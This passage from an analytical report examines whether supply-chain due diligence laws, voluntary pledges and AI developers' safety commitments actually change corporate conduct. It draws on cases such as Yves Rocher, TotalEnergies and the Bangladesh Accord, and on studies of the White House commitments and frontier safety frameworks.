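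The company began repaying them in August 2020, the month after the ban. In March 2021 CBP made a formal finding of forced labour and started seizing gloves. It let the imports resume that September. By then, according to the agency, the company had paid workers more than $30 million and improved their living conditions.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the repayment to anything but the ban. But Top Glove was unusually easy to pressure. Demand for gloves during the pandemic had brought it record profits, and the repayment cost less than 2% of what it earned in the year to August 2021. A supplier with thin margins might not have been able to afford it. CBP also cannot award money to workers. Top Glove repaid them because it wanted to sell in the US again, and a company that can sell its goods elsewhere may choose not to repay its workers.

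### Who is left out, and does it take a disaster?

These arrangements cover only people who make something for a particular buyer or market. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people, who were trapped behind locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, no Accord brand had listed the factory as a supplier, so the council's engineers had never inspected it.

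The Accord also does not cover wages. In November 2026 garment workers in Bangladesh were demanding a minimum wage of 30,000 taka a month, up from 12,500, and unrest had closed 147 factories, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). A worker in a safe building may still be unable to pay her rent. This is more a limit of the contract than a failure, since nobody signed it to set wages, but it helps explain why so many complaints fell outside its scope.

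A more serious concern is that companies may sign such contracts only after a catastrophe. Unions and campaigners had drafted a binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh more than a year before the Rana Plaza building collapsed. Gap took part in the talks but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network. Two days after the collapse, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) named only two companies that had signed, the parent of Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein and a German retailer. The text was ready, but only in the following weeks did staying out become more damaging to a brand's reputation. AI developers might likewise refuse to sign a similar contract until after a catastrophe.

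The tomato buyers are a partial counterexample, because no single disaster led them to join. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers boycotted Taco Bell for four years before its parent company agreed in 2005 to pay the premium, and then campaigned against the other chains in turn. Public pressure can evidently bring companies in without a disaster, but it takes an organisation that can keep it up for years against well-known consumer brands.

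The Accord binds brands only for a fixed term. The Bangladesh part expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its extension. The International Accord announced that they had agreed in February to re-sign the Pakistan programme in its current form. If a brand leaves when its term ends, a factory with an unfinished sprinkler system loses a customer that could have made it finish the work.

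## Have human rights due diligence laws changed corporate conduct?

Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which binds only the brands that signed it, a due diligence law binds every company above a certain size. France passed the first general law of this kind in March 2017. According to the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), the law's supporters in parliament repeatedly cited the Rana Plaza collapse and modelled it on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, which companies had until then been free to ignore.

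These laws require companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Lawyers call this an obligation of means, because a company that took reasonable care has met it even if someone was still harmed. A complainant therefore has to show what the company should have done differently, as well as the harm she suffered.

### Courts, an authority and a right to ask

The French law applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), a summary from the court that hears all these cases, quotes the five things a plan must contain:

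- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
- regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and established suppliers
- action to reduce the risks and prevent serious harm
- a system for receiving alerts, set up in consultation with the company's unions
- monitoring of whether the measures work

Anyone with a legitimate interest can give a company formal notice that it is breaking the law. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order it to comply, with a financial penalty for delay. People who have suffered harm can also sue for damages.

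Germany instead made a public authority responsible for enforcement. Its law took effect in January 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country, and a year later for those with at least 1,000. Companies must run a complaints procedure that workers at their suppliers can use. A worker can also complain to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which must act if she makes a credible case that a company's breach has harmed her or is about to. BAFA can order the company to change its practices and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. But a breach of the statute does not itself create civil liability. The worker can still sue under ordinary liability law, and a German union or NGO can run the case for her, but the statute doesn't help her prove her claim.

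Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, lets anyone ask a larger company in writing how it deals with harm in its operations and supply chain. The company normally has three weeks to answer, and the Consumer Authority can penalise companies that fail to answer. A request will not get anyone compensated, but it is free and may produce evidence for a complaint elsewhere.

| Law | Who enforces it | What a complainant can get |
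| --- | --- | --- |
| France, 2017 | Paris court | An order to correct the plan, or damages |
| Germany, 2023 | BAFA | An investigation, an order to the company, or a fine that goes to the state |
| Norway, 2022 | Consumer Authority | An answer to a written question |
| EU directive, from July 2029 | An authority in each member state | An order or a fine, and damages only where national law allows them |

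### Yves Rocher and the first damages

The first French ruling on the content of a plan concerned the postal group La Poste. The union SUD PTT had sued the company over subcontractors that used undocumented migrants to handle parcels. In December 2023 the court found La Poste's risk map too general to show which dangers were the most serious. It ordered the company to produce a better one and use it to assess subcontractors. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen report in *The Yves Rocher Judgment* that an appeal court upheld the order in June 2025. La Poste had to rewrite its plan, but the parcel workers received nothing directly.

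Workers first received damages under the law in the Yves Rocher case. In 2012 the French cosmetics group bought 51% of two Turkish companies that made and sold Flormar make-up. In early 2018 the union Petrol-İş signed up 157 of the 379 workers at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. By September the factory had dismissed at least 132 union members, and Turkish labour inspectors had concluded that management was oppressing the union, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026). The French parent commissioned an audit, and talks with the workers led to a collective settlement in March 2019.

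Eighty-one former employees, joined by the union and two French NGOs, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sued the parent company in Paris. The women asked for €70,000 each and the men for €45,000. The court ruled on 12 March 2026.

| Claimant | Number | Award | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who had accepted the 2019 settlement | 72 | Nothing | They had given up all further claims over the same harm |
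| Worker who had already won in a Turkish court | 1 | Nothing | He did not show any further loss |
| Workers who submitted only an identity card | 2 | Nothing | They gave no account of how they lost their jobs |
| Other workers | 6 | €8,000 each | They proved that the factory had dismissed them for union membership |
| Petrol-İş | 1 | €40,000 | The dismissals had harmed the union and the workers it represents |
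| Sherpa and ActionAid France | 2 | €1 each | They had asked for a symbolic sum |

The six workers together received €48,000, only slightly more than the union. The law firm Clifford Chance called the compensation "very limited" in *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, and it was far below what the workers had claimed, but it was not trivial by local standards. One of the six, a cleaner, had earned 2,020 lira a month, so his €8,000 was worth about two years' pay at the exchange rate when he lost his job. He testified that he had spent two and a half years looking for work and that nobody wanted to hire a man of 55.

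The 72 had settled with their Turkish employer, and the court held that this also barred their claims against the French parent. That left them in much the same position as the women in Porgera who had signed Barrick's waivers, although unlike those women, they at least had a union present when the terms were negotiated.

The case could also have failed because of where the harm occurred. Under EU rules, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, and the company argued that Turkish law gave the workers only two years to sue. The court held that the French law overrides foreign law in such cases, so the Turkish time limit did not apply.

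The workers had also asked the court to make the group improve its plan, but they dropped this request because the group sold its Turkish companies in 2024. Tata Power similarly escaped the IFC's action plan by repaying its loan. A sale may end a claim for better prevention, even though a claim for past harm survives.

### Would a better plan have saved their jobs?

The company's fault was that its 2017 and 2018 risk maps covered suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries. The company said it had started with the businesses it had the least visibility into and would add the rest later. The court accepted that a company may deal with the most serious risks first, but not that it may leave out all its subsidiaries without assessing them.

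Under the law, a company must pay for harm that it would have avoided by meeting its duties. The court reasoned in four steps:

1. The parent had been warned. A consultancy's audit before the 2012 purchase described how Turkish companies tried to keep unions out, and even named Petrol-İş as the likely union. International Labour Organization reports described the same problem.
2. It knew about the conflict early. Emails from April 2018 discuss the union's arrival and the risk that labour costs would rise by 40%.
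3. It was able to act. The company itself said that it had responded in June 2018 with an action plan and a change of local management.
4. Taking the risk seriously in its plans would therefore have prevented the dismissals.

The company answered that local managers had dismissed the workers, and that a better plan would at most have given the workers a chance of keeping their jobs. According to Bright and colleagues, legal scholars have also criticised the ruling for coming close to presuming causation whenever a plan is deficient, and for treating the company's later response as proof of what it could have done earlier.

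The dates support the critics. Five of the six workers lost their jobs in 2019, after the parent had audited the factory and reorganised its management, so the intervention showed the parent's power but did not protect them. The sixth lost his job on 23 March 2018, more than six weeks before the shareholders' meeting that received the first of the two plans. The emails also suggest that the parent shared its subsidiary's worry about wages. It may have failed to act because it did not want to, in which case a fuller risk map would not have helped.

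But the French duty includes acting on the risk map, and a parent that had publicly named attacks on unions as a serious risk would have found it harder to let the dismissals continue. Claimants would also find a stricter test almost impossible to meet, because only the company knows what it would have done with a better plan. The court's solution is rough but workable. A company pays when a risk materialises if it knew of the risk and had the power to reduce it. The ruling came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *France duty of vigilance landmark decision* (2026).

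### TotalEnergies and what customers do with a product

Three months later the same court had to decide whether a company's plan must cover harm that arises after the company has sold its product. Four NGOs and the City of Paris had sued the oil company TotalEnergies over climate change. Its vigilance plan dealt only with emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought. In 2024 those came to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while its "Scope 3" emissions, which come mainly from customers burning its oil and gas, came to 342 million tonnes.

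TotalEnergies pointed out that the law covers a company and its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but does not mention customers. The Paris Court of Justice avoided this problem by treating the emissions as a result of the company's own activity, for three reasons. Extracting and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it. The company can calculate the emissions, and has published them since 2016. It can also influence them by choosing what to invest in and what energy to sell.

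In its judgment of 25 June 2026, the court gave TotalEnergies six months to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map and set out measures to address them. It refused to order cuts in oil production or set an emissions target, because parliament had left the choice of measures to companies. It did not impose the daily penalty the claimants wanted. TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July, but the order stays in force during the appeal, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The case returns to a judge on 21 January 2027 for a check on the new plan, as the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) sets out.

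Both sides could call this a victory. TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had not restricted its oil and gas projects. The company expects its Scope 3 emissions to grow to around 400 million tonnes by 2030, and it could publish a complete plan that reports this figure without changing it. But the court said a plan's measures must be concrete and consistent with the risks in the company's risk map, so a plan that listed these emissions and did nothing about them ought to fail. How much a judge will demand should become clearer after January.

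French cases are also slow, and even NCPs are quicker on average. The claimants first wrote to TotalEnergies in October 2018 and got a judgment nearly eight years later. The Turkish workers waited almost six years for a judgment after Yves Rocher received formal notice.

### Germany's authority under a reluctant government

BAFA received only a few dozen complaints in the German law's first year and imposed no sanctions. The best-known payment linked to the law followed a strike rather than a complaint. In 2023 truck drivers, many from Georgia and Uzbekistan, stopped work at the Gräfenhausen motorway services near Darmstadt because a Polish haulage group owed them wages. BAFA looked into German companies whose goods the group carried, and the drivers ended the strike that September after an agreement to pay them. The law gave those companies a reason to want the dispute settled, but so did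 the stranded freight and the press coverage, and it is uncertain how much BAFA contributed.

Since then the government has weakened enforcement without changing the law. On 26 September 2025 the economics ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). In November 2025 the online form companies used to file their legally required annual reports went out of service.

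BAFA also lacks staff. Its supply chain department should have 101 posts, but only 83 are filled, and only 38 of those are used for supply chain checks, the ministry admitted to ZDFheute (*Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*). The law covers around 5,000 companies, or about 130 for each of the 38 posts. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at Trier, told the broadcaster that a staff shortage becomes a rule-of-law problem when an authority can no longer enforce a statute.

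Germany's 2023 supply chain law remained in force on 19 August 2026 because a bill to amend it was still waiting for a vote, seven months after the Bundestag had debated the bill. The bill would abolish the annual report and narrow the grounds for fines. Companies would still have to carry out due diligence, as the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) explain in *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*.

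A larger cut may follow. Van Rinsum (2026) reported in *Reformpaket der Koalition* that the governing parties agreed in July 2026 to copy the EU's new, much higher size thresholds into German law. In a legal opinion for a coalition of campaign groups, Grabosch (2026) estimated that the law would then cover 276 companies, about 95% fewer than now. Van Rinsum's headline gave the number as 150. Either way, a worker at a supplier to a German company with 2,000 employees would lose the right to complain to BAFA about that company.

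The campaigners hope to stop this with a clause in the EU directive that is meant to prevent governments from using the directive to weaken existing protection. The main legal question in the dispute is whether the clause still protects the German law now that the EU has weakened the directive.

### What remains of the EU directive

The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, partly so that companies would not face a different law in each country. Directive (EU) 2026/470 cut that directive back before any company had to comply.

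| | 2024 version | After the 2026 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees, for EU companies | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Worldwide turnover, for EU companies | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Right to sue for damages | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |
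| Companies must comply | From July 2027, largest first | From July 2029 |

Ending the common liability rule probably matters most to people seeking compensation. Workers harmed by a French group can still use the 2017 law, but those harmed by a German group have no equivalent. The EU also no longer requires governments to make their liability rules override foreign law, an override that the Turkish workers needed to avoid the two-year limit. France can keep its rule because the directive lets countries go further in some respects, but claimants in other countries cannot count on a similar rule.

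A company covered by the directive must still run a complaints procedure for people it has harmed or may harm, and for unions and NGOs acting on their behalf. If a complaint is well founded, the company must deal with the problem like any other risk it has found. If it caused the harm, alone or jointly, it must provide remediation. People can also submit "substantiated concerns" to the national authority, which must assess them and explain its decision. Unlike an NCP, the authority can issue orders and fines. But the company still judges the complaint first, and an authority as understaffed as BAFA may not check the company's answer.

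### Would these laws cover AI developers?

The French law does not cover any of the leading AI developers as a group based in France. Mistral, the best-known French developer, has far fewer than 5,000 employees. The German law applies, at least for now, to some technology companies with large workforces in Germany.

The EU directive would reach further. It would cover companies based outside the EU if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are well above that threshold. Whether the directive covers OpenAI and Anthropic depends on their European sales in the years before 2029, and fast growth could bring them in. Mistral would have to pass 5,000 employees as well as the turnover threshold, so the directive could cover American developers but not their main European rival.

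Covering AI developers would help some people more than others. The directive applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but on the sales side only to partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A Kenyan worker who labels training data for a contractor could complain to the developer that uses the data. A job applicant rejected by software that another firm built on the developer's model probably could not. The patient in Australia whose records an AI agent exposed would have a better argument if the developer ran the agent itself, because the harm would then come from the developer's own operations.

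The TotalEnergies ruling might suggest a broader approach, since the French law does not mention customers either. But oil does the same damage whoever burns it, while most uses of an AI model harm nobody, so a developer could fairly argue that a discriminatory hiring tool is not the inevitable result of selling access to its model. The developer would have more trouble denying its influence. An oil company cannot take back a barrel, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. The ruling's reasoning could extend to AI if influence counts for as much as inevitability. No court has decided that, and the EU AI Act regulates the models under separate rules.

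### Conduct or paperwork?

The French cases are better evidence that the law changes companies' plans than that it changes their behaviour. In January 2019, three months after the first letter from the NGOs and local authorities, TotalEnergies told them that the law did not cover climate change but agreed to include it in its next plan. Yves Rocher filed its 2017 and 2018 plans with the commercial court registry in June 2020, less than two months after the formal notice. The audit and settlement in Turkey changed something for the workers, but they followed months of protest outside the factory. The French law was already in force, so it may have contributed, but the judgment cannot show how much.

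Anything more than this is hard to measure, because prevented harm leaves no record and big companies were already under pressure from unions, investors and customers. Germany's law allows an unusually good test, because in 2023 it covered companies with 3,000 employees but not those with 2,000. Comparing accidents or wage arrears at the two groups' suppliers in that year would be much more informative than counting published policies, but it would require data from inside thousands of foreign factories. That may be why most of the available evidence is about plans and reports.

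Germany's imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the first year of its supply chain law, according to iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*. iwd, which is critical of the law, is the magazine of an economic institute funded by German employers' associations. It saw the fall as partly a sign that companies were withdrawing from countries whose supply chains are hard to check. Such a withdrawal would be a change of conduct, but it would harm workers whose factories lost orders.

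The fall in imports from Bangladesh doesn't alone prove that the law caused companies to buy less there, because German imports as a whole shrank by about a tenth in 2023, as energy prices came down from their peak and the economy stagnated. A study would have to show that companies under the law cut their purchases by more than companies outside it. The concern is still reasonable, because leaving a risky country is often cheaper than making its factories safer, and a company that leaves no longer has to report on suppliers there.

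In Boudreau's experiment, pressure from buyers made Bangladeshi factories somewhat safer, which gives some reason to think a law could do better. A due diligence law could push more buyers to check on their suppliers as closely as those in the experiment did. It could equally lead them to send every supplier a questionnaire, which costs little and gives them something to show the authority.

### The case for simplification, and the reply

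Business groups say the main result has been questionnaires. Companies covered by Germany's law pass its demands on to smaller suppliers through contracts, so firms that parliament meant to exempt fill in forms for dozens of customers. The Bavarian business federation, in *Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz* (2025), called for Germany to abolish the law. More moderate supporters of simplification would keep the duties but confine them to the largest companies, which have the staff to investigate and place orders large enough to influence suppliers.

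A company that buys 1% of a factory's output has little leverage over it, and a hundred such companies asking the same questions will create a lot of paperwork but do little for safety. But a company's size is a poor guide to the risk in its supply chain. A trading firm with 300 employees can buy the entire output of a dangerous mine, while a bank with 6,000 may have no risky suppliers at all. To reduce wasted effort, a law could require less where the danger is low and more where it is high, whatever the size of the buyer.

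The CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026), from a network of German NGOs, opposes both the end of reporting and the cut in sanctions. Complainants use company reports as evidence, though reporting is easier to give up than sanctions because few people read the reports and a company can write a good one without doing much. The Turkish workers proved Yves Rocher's fault from its published plans, which covered suppliers but left out the factory where they had worked. The NGOs suing TotalEnergies won by comparing the 34 million tonnes in its plan with the 342 million elsewhere in its annual report. Under the German bill, companies would still have to document their due diligence internally, and BAFA could ask to see the records, but a dismissed worker would have to prove her case without them.

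## Do voluntary guidelines and pledges change conduct?

The due diligence that French and German law now requires began as advice in the UN Guiding Principles of 2011. Many standards for multinationals are still voluntary, as were the first promises that AI developers made to governments. Someone who complains to an NCP can hope for a public statement, but many pledges have no body that hears complaints. Those pledges can change conduct only if companies fear embarrassment, copy each other or mean what they sign.

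### Do members of the UN Global Compact behave better?

The largest scheme of this kind is the UN Global Compact, which John Ruggie helped to design before he wrote the Guiding Principles. It began in July 2000 and had more than 10,000 member companies by April 2020. A new member's chief executive signs a letter supporting the Compact's principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The company then reports on its progress every year. The UN does not check the reports, and it expels only companies that repeatedly fail to send one. Ruggie hoped that good practices would spread as members shared their experiences.

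Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether joining the UN Global Compact changes conduct, using data on 2,950 listed US companies between 2000 and 2010, of which 42 were members. They used investor ratings that count a company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as heavy emissions or a labour scandal. Companies can acquire most strengths cheaply, but getting rid of concerns is expensive.

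Compared with non-members over the same years, companies that joined gained 1.45 standard deviations in strengths. But their concerns also rose, by 0.71. In other words, they acquired more policies while their record got worse. (Most companies scored zero on both counts, so a single new policy or scandal moves these figures a lot.)

The result is based on only 42 members, so it needs some care. Companies with more concerns were more likely to join, perhaps because criticism of them was already growing. A company that advertises its UN membership may also attract more scrutiny. Berliner and Prakash tried several corrections for such problems and kept their conclusion, but the evidence that joining failed to reduce harm is stronger than the evidence that joining increased it.

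In *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, Jun Li and Andrew Wu of the University of Michigan used counts of harmful incidents, instead of ratings, to measure the conduct of companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. They found that privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, while listed companies did not. Kosdrosky (2017), summarising the study for the university, reported that listed companies with consumer brands were an exception. This fits the history of the Bangladesh Accord, where pressure fell on brands that shoppers recognised.

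The most favourable result concerns how companies respond to allegations. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, collects allegations against companies and asks them to reply publicly. Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, studied the world's largest multinationals and estimated that members of the UN Global Compact were at least 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply. The pattern held among companies that faced the same allegation. He argues that membership makes replying less risky, because the company can present the incident as a lapse in an otherwise good record. A reply gives a complainant something to dispute, but it doesn't provide a remedy such as payment of her wages.

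Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme, suggests that voluntary pledges work better with outside monitoring. Early studies found that its members did little for the environment beyond what they would have done anyway. The scheme brought in outside monitors in 2005, and Berliner and Prakash cite later research finding that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Other things may have changed too, but the industry and the pledge stayed much the same. Few schemes have followed its example. Thrall reports that, of the initiatives companies run jointly with public bodies, only 13% have any capacity to monitor members and only 8% have any capacity to enforce the rules.

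### What do rankings and disclosure laws add?

Published benchmark scores are meant to put pressure on companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) covers 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. Fewer than 10% assess human rights risks in their supply chains, and fewer than 5% pay a living wage. These assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can score low because it has not acted or because it has not reported what it does.

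Companies that are scored repeatedly have tended to improve, but slowly. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Some companies show that transformative change is possible within five years* reports that nearly 70% of clothing and extractive companies had improved after five assessments. The average gain was only two or three points, although 12 companies did far better. We can't tell how much of this improvement the ranking caused without a similar group of unranked companies for comparison.

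Companies also improve their policies more readily than their treatment of people. In a forced labour benchmark described by the Business and Human Rights Centre, US companies averaged 17 points out of 100. They beat the global average on commitments and governance but fell below it on purchasing practices and remedy. The Centre also reports that in 2022, 91% of the companies in another benchmark disclosed no involvement of workers or communities in designing or running their complaint mechanisms. A company could therefore have a hotline without knowing whether its intended users would be too afraid to use it.

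Disclosure laws require companies to report on their conduct but not to change it. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done about forced labour. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Australia passed a similar law in 2018. John McMillan, who reviewed it for the Australian government in 2023, found no hard evidence that it had yet made a meaningful difference to people living in modern slavery.

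Laws that require action may change conduct more than voluntary pledges do. The Business and Human Rights Centre found that food and drink companies based in places with stronger regulation scored higher on addressing forced labour. Those places may also have stronger unions and a more critical press, so the law probably explains only part of the difference.

### How advice became law

The best argument for voluntary standards is that they supply definitions for later laws, so companies' immediate conduct is not a full measure of the standards' value. Governments agreed on the Guiding Principles partly because the principles created no new legal duties. An earlier UN draft that did set out duties for companies failed, and governments declared in 2004 that it had no legal standing.

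The Guiding Principles divided due diligence into tasks, from assessing harm to reporting on it. The OECD put the same idea into its Guidelines in 2011, and in 2018 it published general guidance arranging the work in six steps. The French parliament had already made most of these tasks required parts of a vigilance plan, and the EU directive later covered them in separate articles. Companies and governments had been discussing what a good risk map looked like for years before a judge in Paris had to decide whether Yves Rocher's was good enough.

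Critics reply that voluntary rules can also delay binding ones by letting companies argue that a law is unnecessary. Due diligence did become law, but the first general statute took six years and the EU's took 13, and the EU then cut its law back. Such laws still don't cover most of the world's companies.

### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

In February 2026 the OECD applied its six due diligence steps to AI. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* covers suppliers of money, data and hardware; companies that develop or deploy AI systems; and companies that use them, such as banks and hospitals. The OECD wrote it with more than 100 experts from governments, companies, unions and civil society. It intends the guidance to help companies follow both the Guidelines and its separate AI principles.

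The table shows how closely the steps match the older standard and the statute that grew out of it. The examples are illustrations.

| Step | Example for an AI developer | UN Guiding Principles | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Build due diligence into policies and management | Make a senior manager responsible for harm to people outside the company | 15, 16 | Article 7 |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | Ask data labellers and their unions about working conditions | 17, 18 | Articles 8, 9 |
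| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce it | Restrict a customer that uses the model for unlawful surveillance | 19 | Articles 10, 11 |
| 4. Track the results | Check whether an agent repeats a mistake after a fix | 20 | Articles 14, 15 |
| 5. Communicate | Publish what went wrong and what changed | 21 | Article 16 |
| 6. Provide a remedy or cooperate in one | Compensate a patient whose records an agent exposed | 22, 29–31 | Article 12 |

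Like the Guiding Principles, the OECD expects companies to provide a remedy when they cause or contribute to harm, but only to use their leverage when they are merely linked to it. It lists the usual five forms of remedy and counts shutting down the AI system among the guarantees of non-repetition. It also suggests having independent panels audit algorithms, which could help a job applicant who suspects discrimination but can't see how the software works.

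Leverage is a particular problem in this industry. The OECD describes developers of general-purpose models as possible "control points", meaning that a few companies deal with a great many others. A developer could therefore improve conduct among thousands of customers. But a small company that finds a problem in the model it buys has little influence over the developer, and the OECD accepts that the company may have no practical way to end the relationship.

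The remedy step also has by far the least guidance. The OECD gives 28 practical suggestions for putting due diligence into policies and management, but only two for remedy. It lists related provisions from other AI rules beside each step, but under remedy it lists none from the EU AI Act, the Hiroshima code (the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers) or the main US risk management framework. This is probably the most useful part of the chapter for complainants, because it shows where the AI rules offer them little help.

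OECD Watch objects that the OECD only implies this gap instead of stating it. It also objects that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do and ignores governments that may misuse AI. It still recommends that campaigners use the guidance to support their complaints and policy work. An NCP that hears a complaint about an AI company now has an official description of what the company should have done.

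### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima code, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, such as identifying risks before release and reporting on a system's limits. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use an OECD website to publish reports on how they follow the code. The OECD checks that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it will not "assess or verify the substance", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

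*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and many did not distinguish what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave results. Some leading model developers mainly referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues still saw value in the exercise, partly because answering the questions helped companies find gaps in their procedures.

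The OECD simplified the questions in May 2026 and added tick-boxes so that readers could compare answers. By September it had received 31 new reports, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* gives the first detailed findings. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

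The whole system matters to people outside the company because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once someone connects it to a hospital database. The 31 are volunteers and range from large companies to at least one with only a few staff, so the share among all developers could be quite different. The reports also cannot show whether the eight made good assessments, but they at least give a journalist or a customer a specific claim to ask about.

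### Did AI developers keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection of unreleased models from theft, and public reporting on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

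| Company | Signed | Share of questions with public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
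| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing that counted towards this commitment. Some may have had good security and sensibly kept quiet about it, and some did not develop the kind of models the commitment was meant to cover. Apple had also had only five months to comply.

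The scores can be too generous as well. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that generate them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions conflicted with it. The scores also can't show that the pledge caused the conduct, since a company such as Anthropic might have tested its models anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so a year and a half later outsiders had to use company websites to work out whether companies had kept them.

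At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those limits. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

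The other twelve companies had published their frameworks, as promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by using commitments already in other companies' frameworks.

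Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any public sign that a company had done what it said it would. Stelling and colleagues assessed how much a company had committed itself to, by a standard that older industries took decades to reach. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written text, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

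The most worrying findings concern how companies worded their commitments. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who could make that decision. Several judged their own risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Some also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. A developer can technically keep a promise to have limits even if it rewrites them when a new model approaches them.

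### How a pledge becomes enforceable

Existing consumer protection law can apply to companies' public statements, because it generally prohibits misleading customers. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, none of it as compensation for the factory workers.

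The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in San Francisco in November 2026 are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the statutes Kasky used. But such claims work best against false statements of fact. A court can check whether a developer tested a model as it said it did, but it would find very little to disprove in a statement that the developer "may consider" a pause. Companies can also protect themselves by saying less, which would leave complainants with even less evidence.

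A customer can write a developer's pledge into a contract. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could take good Hiroshima reports into account when they choose suppliers. A hospital could go further and require a developer to follow its own safety framework, report incidents within days and pay for harm to patients. The hospital could sue if the developer broke the terms, but a patient normally could not unless the contract gave her that right, just as villagers normally cannot enforce a development bank's loan agreement. A national health service may be able to insist on such a clause, but a single clinic has to accept the developer's standard terms.

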